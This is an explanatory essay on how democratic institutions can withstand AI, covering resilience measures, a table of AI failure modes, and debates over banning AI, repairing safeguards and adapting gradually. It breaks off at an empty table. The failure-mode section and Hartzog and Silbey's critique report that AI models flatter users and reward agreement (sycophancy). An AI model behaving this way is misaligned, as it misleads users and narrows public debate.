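# Making democratic institutions resilient to AI: repair, adaptation and redesign

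## What resilience means for democratic institutions

Democratic resilience is the ability to remain a democracy after heavy pressure, such as a pandemic, a financial crisis or an elected government that sets out to disable the courts. Wolfgang Merkel's *What is Democratic Resilience and How Can We Strengthen It?* (2023) traces the word to materials physics, where it describes a material that springs back to its original state after being bent. Writers on democracy took it up in earnest in the mid-2010s, mostly without defining it. Shah and Runey's *What is democratic resilience?* (2025) cites a review of 748 academic publications, fewer than 8 per cent of which explained the term meaningfully.

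Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it easy to write a petition, draft an appeal or process a benefits claim, and the institutions that handle these things developed when all of them took human effort. If resilience means springing back, the aim is to return those institutions to their earlier condition, but if it means something more, their form may have to change.

### Institutions, organisations and values

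A democratic institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms through which a people governs itself. Elections, courts, legislatures, public administration and a free press are examples. An organisation is a particular body, with staff and a budget, that does an institution's work at a given time. In everyday language, the same word often refers to both. "Parliament" can mean a procedure for making law in public or the several hundred people who carry it out. Merkel (2025), in *What is democratic resilience?*, similarly describes the main arenas of a democracy both as sets of norms and procedures and as the actors who work within them.

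An organisation can survive while the institution it serves weakens, as happened in Poland. After the Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it refused to recognise judges whom the outgoing government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, seated loyalists in their place and installed a sympathetic judge as the court's president (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, 2025). The tribunal kept its name and legal powers, but Poland lost much of the independent review of legislation that it had provided. An institution can also outlast an organisation. A country might close its electoral commission and give the work to a different body without harming its elections.

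Democratic institutions serve the values of self-rule, participation and civil liberties. Self-rule means that people with democratic authority actually make the governing decisions. Participation means that citizens have a part in those decisions beyond living with the results. Civil liberties, such as free speech, free association and the right to vote, make the other two possible. Different kinds of institutions can serve the same value, and the existing ones often serve it poorly. Many countries where people now worry about recovering democracy had a flawed one to begin with.

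Merkel's 2023 definition of resilience describes a regime that absorbs challenges and adapts to new conditions without damage to democracy's "defining principles, functions and norms". The 2025 version changes this phrase to "norms, functions and institutions", which, read strictly, adds institutions to the things to be protected. In both texts, Merkel still accepts that new institutions can restore democratic rights, provided they come about through democratic procedures and conform to the constitution. The earlier text adds that new procedures may serve democratic principles "perhaps even better" than the old. On that reading, an institution should be judged by how well it serves self-rule, participation and liberty, much more than by its age.

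### Recovering and adapting

The best-known academic account, Merkel and Lührmann's *Resilience of democracies* (2021), lists three ways a democracy can respond to a challenge. It can withstand the challenge without changing, adapt through internal changes, or recover without losing its democratic character. Bianchi and colleagues draw two components of resilience from Merkel's work: the ability to withstand authoritarian threats, and the capacity to adapt and become more durable and more democratic. *Democratic resilience in Europe* (Youngs and Panchulidze, 2025) similarly divides resilience into resistance to crises and democratic renewal.

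Resilience has two working meanings. The first is restoration, in which institutions return to the form they had before a crisis. The second also includes redesign, in which an institution changes its form so that it can do its job under new conditions. Shah and Runey find that most scholars lean towards the first, and they report the criticism that returning to the status quo can reinforce pre-existing weaknesses and injustices.

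Restoration does have advantages. The old arrangements have legal standing, people know how they work, and anyone can check whether they are back. Adaptation has no such fixed standard, which makes it easier to abuse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, European governments adapted quickly by taking emergency powers and suspending rights, which moved power from parliaments to executives. Courts and parliaments then reversed most of this shift. They demanded regular reviews of the emergency measures, and judges forced several governments to retract quarantine and testing rules. Youngs and Panchulidze conclude that overall levels of democracy in Europe are now higher than when the pandemic began. Restoration was a sensible goal in this case because the emergency ended.

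### Measuring resilience

The most widely used measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that gathers the judgements of more than 4,000 country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers suffrage, free and fair elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. Researchers use the index to track backsliding, a gradual loss of democratic quality that elected governments usually lead. They also use it to distinguish three kinds of resilience.

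Onset resilience means that backsliding never starts. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, finds that 54 per cent of contemporary democracies have shown it since 1994, including Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland. Breakdown resilience means that backsliding starts but stops before the country becomes an autocracy. The brief counts only nine such cases between 1900 and 2023, with Brazil and Poland among the recent ones. Bounce-back resilience means that democracy breaks down but returns after a short period of autocracy, as in Zambia and the Maldives. Over the same period, this happened in 46 per cent of the backsliding episodes that began in democracies.

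Calling a democracy resilient after it has collapsed stretches the word, and there is some evidence that recovering from collapse depends on different strengths than avoiding it. *Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott, 2024) builds an index of countries' capacity to cope with shocks and tests it on up to 117 countries since 2000. Countries with higher capacity were more likely to avoid serious decline and to avoid breakdown, but the study could not confirm any substantial effect on recovery. The study is exploratory, but its results are a reason not to treat resilience as a single quantity.

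A country that falls from, say, 0.70 to 0.50 on the index and then climbs back to 0.70 has made a U-turn. If it climbs to 0.78, above where it started, it has made a J-turn. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) adds an L shape for a recovery that stops well short of the starting point, at 0.60 for instance. It counts an episode only if the decline and the recovery are both substantial and the recovery is in some real sense a reaction to the decline. Ghana's democratisation from 1992 therefore does not count as a reaction to its 1981 coup, because a settled regime had ruled for the decade in between. Of the 98 turnarounds identified between 1900 and 2022, 93 per cent were U-shaped or J-shaped.

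That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a U-turn is defined by the change in a country's score, not by the level it reaches. An autocracy that falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and returns to 0.30 has also made a U-turn. Bianchi and colleagues point out that in 36 of the 68 U-turns in that period, the country was undemocratic both before and after, and that nearly 90 per cent of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to hold the recovered level for five years.

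### Why a perfect restoration can still fail

The index has another limit, which matters more for AI. It tracks the quality of elections and freedoms, and it contains no measure of how much work an institution can get through. Consider an invented office that hears appeals against benefit decisions:

- Before the crisis, the office can decide 1,000 appeals a month and 800 arrive, so no backlog forms.
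- After a perfect restoration, the office can again decide 1,000 a month but 4,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 3,000 every month.

Within a year 36,000 people are waiting, a backlog that would take three years to clear even if nobody filed another appeal. Although every rule and every post is back in place, the right of appeal has become close to worthless. In Croissant and Lott's account of whole political systems, a regime likewise copes when its capacity matches the intensity of the stress, and is likely to decline or break down when the stress far exceeds that capacity. Their "capacity" is much broader than one office's monthly output.

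A government could respond by cutting the number of appeals, hiring more staff, or changing the procedure so that each case takes less reading. Restoration alone does none of these. It can be enough when the load falls without help, as it did for health ministries after the pandemic. There is little reason to expect this with machine-written text, which has become cheaper to produce, with no obvious reason for the cost to rise again.

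### Pressure from inside

A stressor is anything that reduces an institution's ability to register what citizens want, to decide on it, or to answer for the result. Stressors can be exogenous, coming from outside a society as an invasion does, or endogenous, arising from the society's own workings. The standard example of an endogenous stressor is an elected leader who dismantles checks on executive power, and V-Dem describes contemporary backsliding as happening "from within and under a legal façade". Rising inequality is another example, but the boundary is not always clear, and Merkel's 2025 model classes economic inequality as an external challenge, along with war, migration and the shift away from fossil fuels. The model's four challenges do not include AI, though Merkel says the list is incomplete.

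AI counts as endogenous because firms and states inside the society build, buy and use it. An agency that automates its casework has chosen to do so, and the appeals that flood another agency come from its own citizens and their software. A society can therefore change how it builds and deploys AI, through law, procurement or refusal, an option it does not have with a virus. But the institutions that would have to make that choice are the ones under strain. The term fits smaller countries less neatly, since most cannot train a leading model themselves and much of the technology comes from abroad, though they still decide whether to install it in their tax offices.

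### The governance loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, March 2026) describes government as a loop with three stages, a model adapted from older political science that helps show where AI might do damage. In the input stage, citizens send demands and information to institutions by voting, protesting, suing, petitioning or contacting an office. In the processing stage, institutions weigh these inputs and turn them into decisions through parliamentary debate, judicial reasoning or administrative casework. In the feedback stage, they report the decisions and the reasons for them in a form that people can understand, contest and use when they next take part. The model is a simplification, since real institutions often do several of these things at once.

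The links between the stages matter as much as the stages themselves. Suppose an agency invites public comments and checks every commenter's identity so that no one can comment under many names. Officials still tend to read a well-argued comment as a sign that the writer cares and knows something about the subject. Once most people use AI to draft their comments, good writing no longer indicates either. The agency can then misjudge what the public wants, even though every comment is genuine and admissible.

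Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could break the loop. The table below lists them roughly in order, from the beliefs citizens bring to the loop to the authority it produces, though power concentration affects every stage. The last column shows how each failure relates to alignment, the methods developers use to make a model helpful, safe and obedient to its intended rules.

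| Failure mode | What happens | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of arguments in public debate narrows | Current methods cause it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden the views those users already hold | Current methods cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap comments, appeals and requests exceed what officials can read | Persists however good the alignment |
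| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to produce than to check and correct | Persists however good the alignment |
| Unauditable authority | No one can reliably reconstruct why an AI system reached a decision | Better alignment research helps in part |
| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model takes on values its developer wrote into it | Current methods cause it |
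| Power concentration | AI replaces citizens' work and cooperation, so institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | Persists however good the alignment |

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, but sorting them by alignment is still useful because it shows who can fix which problems.

Congestion persists even when AI models behave well. An honest model that refuses every harmful request will still write a good appeal for anyone who asks, and a million appeals will overwhelm an office even if they are all good. Alignment helps a little with the epistemic flood, since a model that declines to imitate a politician's voice prevents the crudest fakes, but accurate and lawful material also takes time to check. Power can also become concentrated without any misbehaviour, because even a perfectly aligned system displaces the clerk whose job it does.

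When alignment methods cause the failure, the training has worked roughly as its designers planned. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful and safe, so unusual answers tend to earn less reward and the model expresses a narrower range of ideas. Contested questions often have no correct answer to check against, so the same training rewards agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Normative centralization happens through the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. A government that buys the model also gets those rules, and the problem arises when the model follows them exactly.

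Unauditable authority belongs partly to each group. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer, and technical research could narrow that gap. But that research would not reduce the number of automated decisions or remove the trade secrecy that keeps auditors out.

How firm these categories are depends on how one defines alignment. If an aligned assistant is one that serves its user's real interests, then flattery is a failure of alignment, and better training should reduce it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect that training models to be less sycophantic would weaken belief reinforcement. Normative centralization is harder to reduce, because somebody has to choose a model's values whatever the training method. Developers cannot clear an agency's backlog by improving a model's behavior, so the remedy for congestion has to come from the agency or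 the legislature above it.

There are four competing positions on how to make democratic institutions resilient to AI. The first is to keep AI out of civic institutions, so that humans still make the decisions and deal with citizens. The second is to repair ordinary safeguards, such as independent courts and clean elections, and adapt them gradually as problems appear. A third, more ambitious position is to create new ways of taking part and deciding, such as citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. The fourth is for citizens to rebuild their bargaining power, which is the influence they have because the state needs their work, taxes, military service or consent. Its supporters argue that institutions will otherwise stop responding to people they no longer need.

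## The case for keeping AI out of civic institutions

Opponents of AI in civic institutions want humans to keep judging cases, teaching students, reporting news and answering citizens. Their most developed argument is *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by two Boston University law professors (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025). *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", a phrase kept in the June 2026 revision, and applies this to the rule of law, higher education, the free press and civic life. Its definition of AI includes predictive and automated decision systems as well as chatbots.

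### How institutions do their work

Hartzog and Silbey begin with the sociological point that people accept what institutions produce, such as a court's judgments or a university's graduates, largely because of how it was produced. Each member of an institution has a role in a hierarchy, so outsiders can tell who made a decision and who has the power to correct it. This hierarchy can serve democracy, since a defendant can appeal only because one court stands above another.

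On this account, expertise is as much a shared practice as a body of knowledge. Senior doctors correct junior ones, and people who take over a post learn their predecessors' working knowledge and adapt it to new conditions. This slow transfer keeps the institution's knowledge up to date.

Institutions also need moments when someone can object. Hartzog and Silbey's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw a computer warning of an American missile attack and, against orders, did not report it to his superiors. The warning was a system error. Whistleblowers do something similar when less is at stake, as do employees who tell a manager a decision is wrong.

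### Three charges against AI

Critics who say AI erodes expertise argue that it harms an institution whether its answers are right or wrong. When AI gives a right answer, the people who would have worked it out get less practice, and newcomers lose a chance to learn from them. When it gives a wrong answer, somebody has to catch and fix the mistake, or the public suffers from it. Khan (2026), in *Knowledge Intermediaries*, raises the concern about lost practice in law, arguing that fabricated citations have distracted attention from the larger problem of lawyers and scholars handing over their own research and reasoning to AI.

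Journalism shows how the process might unfold. Cheap machine-written articles compete with a newspaper for attention, and refuting a false one takes far more effort than producing it. This pressure leads the newspaper to use AI for its own research and drafting. Reporters get less practice at judging which questions to ask, and AI can't give them the courage to ask one that will anger someone powerful. Stories grow more alike, and readers stop treating the paper as an authority. A ban on AI in the newsroom would interrupt only the later steps, because machine-written articles from elsewhere would still compete with the newspaper.

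Parts of this argument are out of date. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI can only draw on the past, rarely produces an original idea, and may degenerate as it trains on its own output. But models have kept improving, and the strongest now produce original research. Better models do make half of the dilemma worse, because people have less reason to practise their own skills the more often a machine is right. The evidence for skill loss is still thin. One study that Hartzog and Silbey rely on asked knowledge workers about their own mental effort but did not test what they could still do without AI.

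The second charge is that AI bypasses human judgement. When an office automates a decision, the people who design the system choose in advance which factors count, rather than the official handling the case. Once the rule is built into software, officials can no longer explain it, citizens can no longer dispute it, and there is no employee who might refuse to apply it.

Hartzog and Silbey illustrate this with an imagined fraud trial. The judge imposes a sentence well above what the prosecutor recommended and what similar defendants recently received. The judge explains that an AI system has balanced deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation in a way that is unknowable but reliable. Because nobody can state the reasons for the sentence, the defendant cannot challenge them. Other defendants cannot tell whether they would get the same treatment, which undermines equal justice.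 A mitigating factor such as "takes responsibility" also calls for a judgement about a person's story, which a probability does not capture.

Some evidence supports the worry about equal treatment. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges* describes an experiment in which Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Chen found that the answers were inconsistent over time, so two litigants with the same question might get different answers a few months apart. A court could reduce this problem by keeping to one version of a model, but that would not supply the missing reasons.

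Still, the imagined trial proves less than it seems to, because the objection is to punishment without reasons. A human judge who gave no reasons would be just as objectionable, and a published formula that anyone could check would be less so. An opaque AI system does make such punishment easier to impose and to excuse.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people. Colleagues and students consult a machine instead of one another, and assistants that flatter their users give them less practice handling disagreement. People who rarely deal with one another have less reason to trust each other or to follow shared rules.

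Hartzog and Silbey's university example is a controversy at Northeastern University over teaching with generative AI. In their account, students who discover that a chatbot did their teacher's work lose faith in the teacher, then in what they are learning. In time the university finds it harder to justify its fees, and its research loses public support. They describe AI as replacing professors, although the press report they cite is about professors who used ChatGPT.

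The survey evidence concerns people's feelings and does not show that any school or workplace stopped functioning. Among workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for the recipient, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. In a survey on AI in schools, half of the students agreed that using it in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Munger (2026), in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects universities to survive AI by reinventing themselves, as they have for centuries, though perhaps in a form their members will dislike. That would not reassure Hartzog and Silbey, because a university can keep its name and buildings after it has stopped passing on expertise.

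### Damage from AI that works as intended

*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises Hartzog and Silbey's claim as one about AI that is "working exactly as intended", whereas most warnings about AI in government concern errors, bias or misuse. Their argument rests on affordances, the properties of an object that suggest how to use it, as the shape of a mug suggests lifting it. AI encourages people to hand over a task, accept the answer and skip a conversation, which are also the reasons for buying it. An agency that installs AI to save staff time has succeeded when fewer people look at each case, but that also leaves fewer people who might object.

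Hartzog and Silbey argue that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken any safeguards on AI. They are responding to a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson under which agencies would keep clear lines of human accountability, make sure that staff can verify the system's work, and leave AI out wherever it would undermine legitimacy.

Much of the argument depends on the prediction that managers will erode rules governing how they use AI. This prediction is about incentives more than technology, and if it is right, managers will probably also erode a ban. Hartzog and Silbey themselves mention a case in which institutions resisted such incentives. When commercial legal databases offered discounts to law schools that would train students on their products, universities built free public databases instead.

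Hartzog and Silbey's leading example from government is just as ambiguous. The US Department of Government Efficiency used AI to monitor federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. But Hartzog and Silbey themselves say that authoritarian leaders are deploying AI to hollow out public institutions, so the example provides little evidence about AI used by officials who want their institution to work.

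It is also unclear whether the fault lies in AI itself. Hartzog and Silbey sometimes blame its "current design" and sometimes call the damage inevitable once AI is everywhere. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the AI critic Gary Marcus praises the article but reads its argument as applying to current approaches, not every possible one. If he is right, institutions could ask for different systems, whereas they can only refuse to use AI if the damage is inevitable.

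### What to reserve, ban and slow down

On this view, an institution should reserve certain roles for people, such as the judge who decides a case, the teacher who assesses a student and the editor who answers for a story. These people should do the work themselves as well as hold the title, because an official who approves 200 machine-written decisions an hour is not really deciding any of them. The institution should also reserve some junior work that AI could do more cheaply, because future judges and editors learn by doing it.

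Some steps should stay slow. A hearing in person, a second reader or a pause before a penalty takes effect gives someone time to notice a mistake or refuse to go along with it. But not all slowness is worth keeping. Schneier points out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. That difficulty also kept out people with a good case who could not write well. An institution cannot restore the limit by giving up AI, because the people who send submissions can still use it.

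Hartzog and Silbey do not propose these reserved roles and deliberate delays as a programme. Their firmest proposal is to impose outright bans on practices that do more harm than good, including facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. They consider voluntary ethics principles, individual consent and risk-management guardrails inadequate. They also recommend tackling inequality, reforming elections and corporate governance, and starting locally with schools and municipalities. They do not call for a general ban on AI in courts, universities or newsrooms, and they concede in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix these institutions.

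Hartzog has been more specific elsewhere, mostly about regulating companies. In *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) asked for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and for rules requiring a sound basis before anyone deploys a system. *Against AI Half Measures*, written with Neil Richards and two others, also covers design rules, liability and a private right to sue.

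In *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein interviewed Silbey and Hartzog, and they discussed the gap between a death sentence and these remedies. They also discussed the case for using tools made for a particular institution instead of general-purpose AI. If such a tool could support a court without weakening it, the sensible policy would be selective adoption, which is much milder than the article's title.

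### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to its abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to judge AI against an unstated baseline of institutions as they ought to work, with courts that hold power to account and universities that inquire freely. Real institutions often fall short of this, and AI might repair some of their failings, though Perlman regards confident predictions in either direction as simplifications.

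Legal help is the best example of what people could lose if AI is kept out. Americans have no constitutional right to a lawyer in civil cases. According to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, low-income Americans get too little help with more than nine in ten of their substantial civil legal problems, including disputes over housing and health care. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer must often choose between imperfect advice from a chatbot and no advice at all.

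Perlman's point is strong when citizens use AI to reach an institution, but weaker when the institution uses AI to make decisions about them, because a tenant gains little from a judge who delegates the ruling to AI. Wider access can also add to the strain on courts. In *Force Multiplier?*, Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones call AI a "stress test" for legal institutions, bringing both real gains in access to justice and a structural risk to the system.

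Using today's institutions as the baseline also has a weakness. If AI erodes skills, the loss may stay hidden until the current experts retire, so a comparison made now would show the time saved but miss much of the lost skill.

### A decay already under way

In April 2026, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He notes drily that Perlman used the AI model Claude to help draft the reply. Horwitz admires Hartzog and Silbey's attention to roles and norms but finds their remedies too general. He also argues that the weakening of hierarchy they attribute to AI began before it. In 2020, for example, reporters at *The New York Times* criticised the editor of its opinion pages, James Bennet, over whom they had no authority. The publisher gave in to staff demands and later fired Bennet. In Horwitz's view, a properly functioning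 newspaper would have told the reporters to mind their own business.

Others will see that episode differently. Hartzog and Silbey value employees who challenge their superiors, and the reporters could claim to have done that. It is harder to dispute that civic decline predates AI. Hartzog and Silbey themselves cite Robert Putnam's finding that Americans began to withdraw from community life in the last third of the twentieth century. Horwitz asks, without settling the question, whether AI simply reflects attitudes to institutions that people already held. On that view, AI is an "accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire", and keeping it out could slow the damage but would not repair it.

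Horwitz also attributes the disagreement to different approaches to risk. Perlman wants an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as applying a precautionary principle, under which society restricts something without waiting for full proof of harm, because the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

### Where precaution is justified

Precaution makes most sense where people accept a result because of how other people reached it. Even software that could predict every election perfectly from survey data could not replace the vote, because voting gives the winner authority. Jury verdicts, criminal sentences and acts of parliament depend on their procedures in much the same way, so a machine could not replace those procedures by being more accurate. Andrews and McCants (2026) apply this reasoning to prosecutors in *How to Keep AI From Destroying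 Prosecution*. They hold that legitimate legal action will always need human judgement, but would still let prosecutors use AI as a tool.

Plenty of work in these institutions carries no authority of its own. If a court uses AI to translate a form or schedule a hearing room, the useful questions are how often the AI fails, what it costs and what people had before. Perlman's comparison fits these uses, and a ban could leave someone who does not speak the court's language worse off without making the court more legitimate.

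The possible loss of expertise justifies going somewhat further. A court can cancel a software contract within a year, but replacing a generation of clerks who never learned to analyse a case would take much longer. Even where AI is faster, the court should keep training enough people to do the work without it. This precaution sacrifices much less than banning the software would.

Many public decisions involve both clerical work and judgment. In a benefits appeal, software can sort the files and check the arithmetic, while an official hears the claimant, decides whether the account is credible and signs the written reasons for the decision. An overloaded office would still have to hire enough officials to hear and judge appeals properly.

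## The case for repairing ordinary safeguards and adapting gradually

Supporters of repair point out that democracies were already in trouble when people began using AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through multiple steps with little supervision. By 2025 just over a quarter of humanity lived in an electoral or liberal democracy, down from almost half in 2016. If the main causes of this decline are political and economic, the remedies probably are too. Many are familiar, such as independent courts and limits on political money.

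Many people who work on AI and democracy share this diagnosis. In *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) drew on interviews that the Packard Foundation commissioned in 2025 with 40 researchers, funders, advocates and technologists. They describe AI as an "accelerant", Horwitz's word for its role in civic decline, acting on systems already under strain. They say capable and accountable institutions could gain from AI, while weak ones may get weaker. The interviews are informed opinion, largely from American organisations, so they can't be used to determine how much of the strain AI causes.

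### Four pressures older than AI agents

Most versions of the argument begin with economic stagnation and inequality. Voters whose lives are getting better tend to avoid risk, so they choose parties that promise modest change and leave the constitution alone. When their living standards stall while other people grow rich, they benefit less from the status quo and are more willing to back a leader who promises to overturn it, even one who also attacks the courts. Statistical studies find that rising inequality predicts democratic backsliding.

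After China joined the World Trade Organization, much US manufacturing moved there. Unemployment took more than a decade to come back down, and the replacement jobs were generally worse. Along with cultural conflicts, these losses helped create a group of voters with little stake in the existing order. Supporters of repair expect AI agents to displace office workers in a similar way, with most of the gains going to a few companies and their owners. Cheaper services might offset some of the harm, but two decades of useful digital products have not kept voters from turning to the far right. The comparison holds only if agents displace workers on a similar scale.

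The second pressure is a damaged public sphere. One of the better-supported complaints is that platforms mix true and false material until users struggle to tell them apart. Users also come to believe that an algorithm has duped everyone who disagrees with them, which gives them little reason to listen to opponents or to accept losing to them. The damage is easy to exaggerate, though. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that offered to steer voters using Facebook data, seems to have oversold its abilities, and most people do not live in sealed filter bubbles.

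AI agents would make this worse because they can defend a false claim with reasons and sources, whereas a simple bot posts a slogan and is exposed when someone questions it. People who can't tell whether they are talking to a person may stop taking part. Some who stay could use their own agents to screen out every opinion they dislike.

The third pressure is corporate capture, which can leave a country with very little self-rule even when its elections are fair. Companies and rich donors gain influence over elected officials by funding campaigns and lobbying. Technology companies also govern people directly, since the design of a platform determines what its users can see and do there.

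Agents could increase both kinds of power. US employers pay more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together took in about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If agents diverted a sixth of that wage bill to the five companies, their revenue would roughly double. Someone who uses one company's agent to shop, read the news and contact the government also gives that company some control over all three activities. Companies would have less of this control if people could easily switch agents, but digital markets have tended to consolidate.

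The last pressure is autocratic legalism, the use of lawful procedures by elected leaders to disable the checks on them. Scholars coined the term to describe Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, but Hungary has become the standard example. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without any other party. The new majority then took these steps:

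1. It changed how judges reach the Constitutional Court. Nominations had required agreement among several parties, and now the governing side could make them alone.
2. When the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took most tax and budget laws out of the court's reach and passed the tax again.
3. Parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. It also adopted a new constitution with only the governing parties' votes.
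4. It lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which opened up more than 200 posts. The European Union's highest court later ruled against this change, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.
5. It staffed a new media council with its own nominees and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 per cent of the vote.

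Fidesz took each step through a validly passed law, so opponents could not point to a single moment when a coup had taken place. Poland's Law and Justice party never had a constitutional majority, so it had to defy rules that Fidesz could rewrite.

The other pressures help a leader get this far. Stagnation leads people to vote for such a leader, and a distrustful public finds it harder to agree on what is happening. To stay in power, the leader also needs people to watch opponents and carry out orders. AI agents could do much of this work, searching video, speech and text for particular individuals and acting on what they find, without an official who could refuse. Leaders with authoritarian aims learn from one another, so a method that works in one country can spread to others.

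### Why institutions might have time

If AI mostly adds to old pressures, how fast it does so matters a great deal. The best-known argument that there is time to adjust is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, not that it is trivial. They distinguish the invention of new methods from three later stages, which are developing products, deciding to adopt them, and diffusion, the wider spread of their use. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages depend on people changing how they work.

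Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had rearranged whole buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

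AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can go wrong in ways that developers miss. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

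Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so there are many points at which to intervene. An agency can decline to buy a system, a legislature can attach conditions, and a court can order a halt. They expect this to hold even if AI begins to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology.

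They therefore favour a policy of resilience, meaning preparation to limit damage instead of trying to foresee and prevent every harm. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, and could do so without understanding every possible trading algorithm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) likewise looks for ways to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy their effects, with election manipulation as one of its examples.

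This view resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's. Hayek held that useful knowledge is scattered among so many people that no central planner can gather it, and that societies find workable rules largely through trial and correction. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor want control over AI kept at the lowest possible level, and they prefer several regulators to one. If a school district chooses a bad chatbot, the mistake harms one district and the others can learn from it. The argument is weaker when every district buys from the same supplier, or when the mistake is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to compensate people who lose from automation and to consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism, so they don't rely on spontaneous adjustment alone.

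Election campaigns are a good example of how institutions can adjust without anyone designing the change. If a new tool gives one party an advantage, its rivals can copy it before the next election. Changing people's votes is also difficult, and past alarms about radio, television and social media mostly overstated how easily campaigns could do it. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

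But rivals can cancel out the effects of each other's tools only if they have comparable money and access, and a government that controls the broadcasters can deny its opponents that access. Even when the effects do cancel out, this protects the election result more than the debate. Two parties that flood voters with machine-written messages may gain no advantage over each other, but voters still have to sort through the messages.

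### What repair would involve

The programme follows fairly directly from the four pressures. Competition authorities would stop AI companies from buying up rivals or locking in users, and campaign finance rules would limit how far those companies could turn wealth into political influence. Narayanan and Kapoor would also encourage the open release of models to spread power. They admit that open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one ever appeared.

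In Hungary, Fidesz could remake the court because a single election had given it the power to amend the constitution. This suggests that court reform should require parliament to approve any change to how judges are appointed both before and after a general election. The rule would also slow down good reforms, including attempts to undo the damage after an autocratic government has lost office.

Administrative capacity means having enough competent staff to do the work and to judge what a software supplier is selling. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently after inadequate testing. Moving too slowly is also harmful, because people who can't get government help with taxes or benefits will ask a commercial chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint that American agencies have a "procedure fetish", which can undermine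 the legitimacy their procedures are supposed to protect.

Existing law covers some of the harm. A landlord who rejects applicants because of their race breaks housing law, whether a person or a program makes the choice. Shevin and colleagues suggest that if AI mainly automates discrimination or monopoly behaviour, stronger enforcement of civil rights and antitrust law may be enough. If AI enables new forms of persuasion or autonomous coordination on a large scale, governments may need new tools. Some supporters of repair accept this and want transparency rules for companies that sell AI companions and limits on state surveillance.

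Institutions can repair their safeguards and adapt gradually without keeping AI out. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. It cites bans on AI legal advice as an example.

### When AI moves faster than expected

Gradual adaptation takes time, and AI has repeatedly advanced faster than experts predicted, leaving less time to adapt. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

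| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
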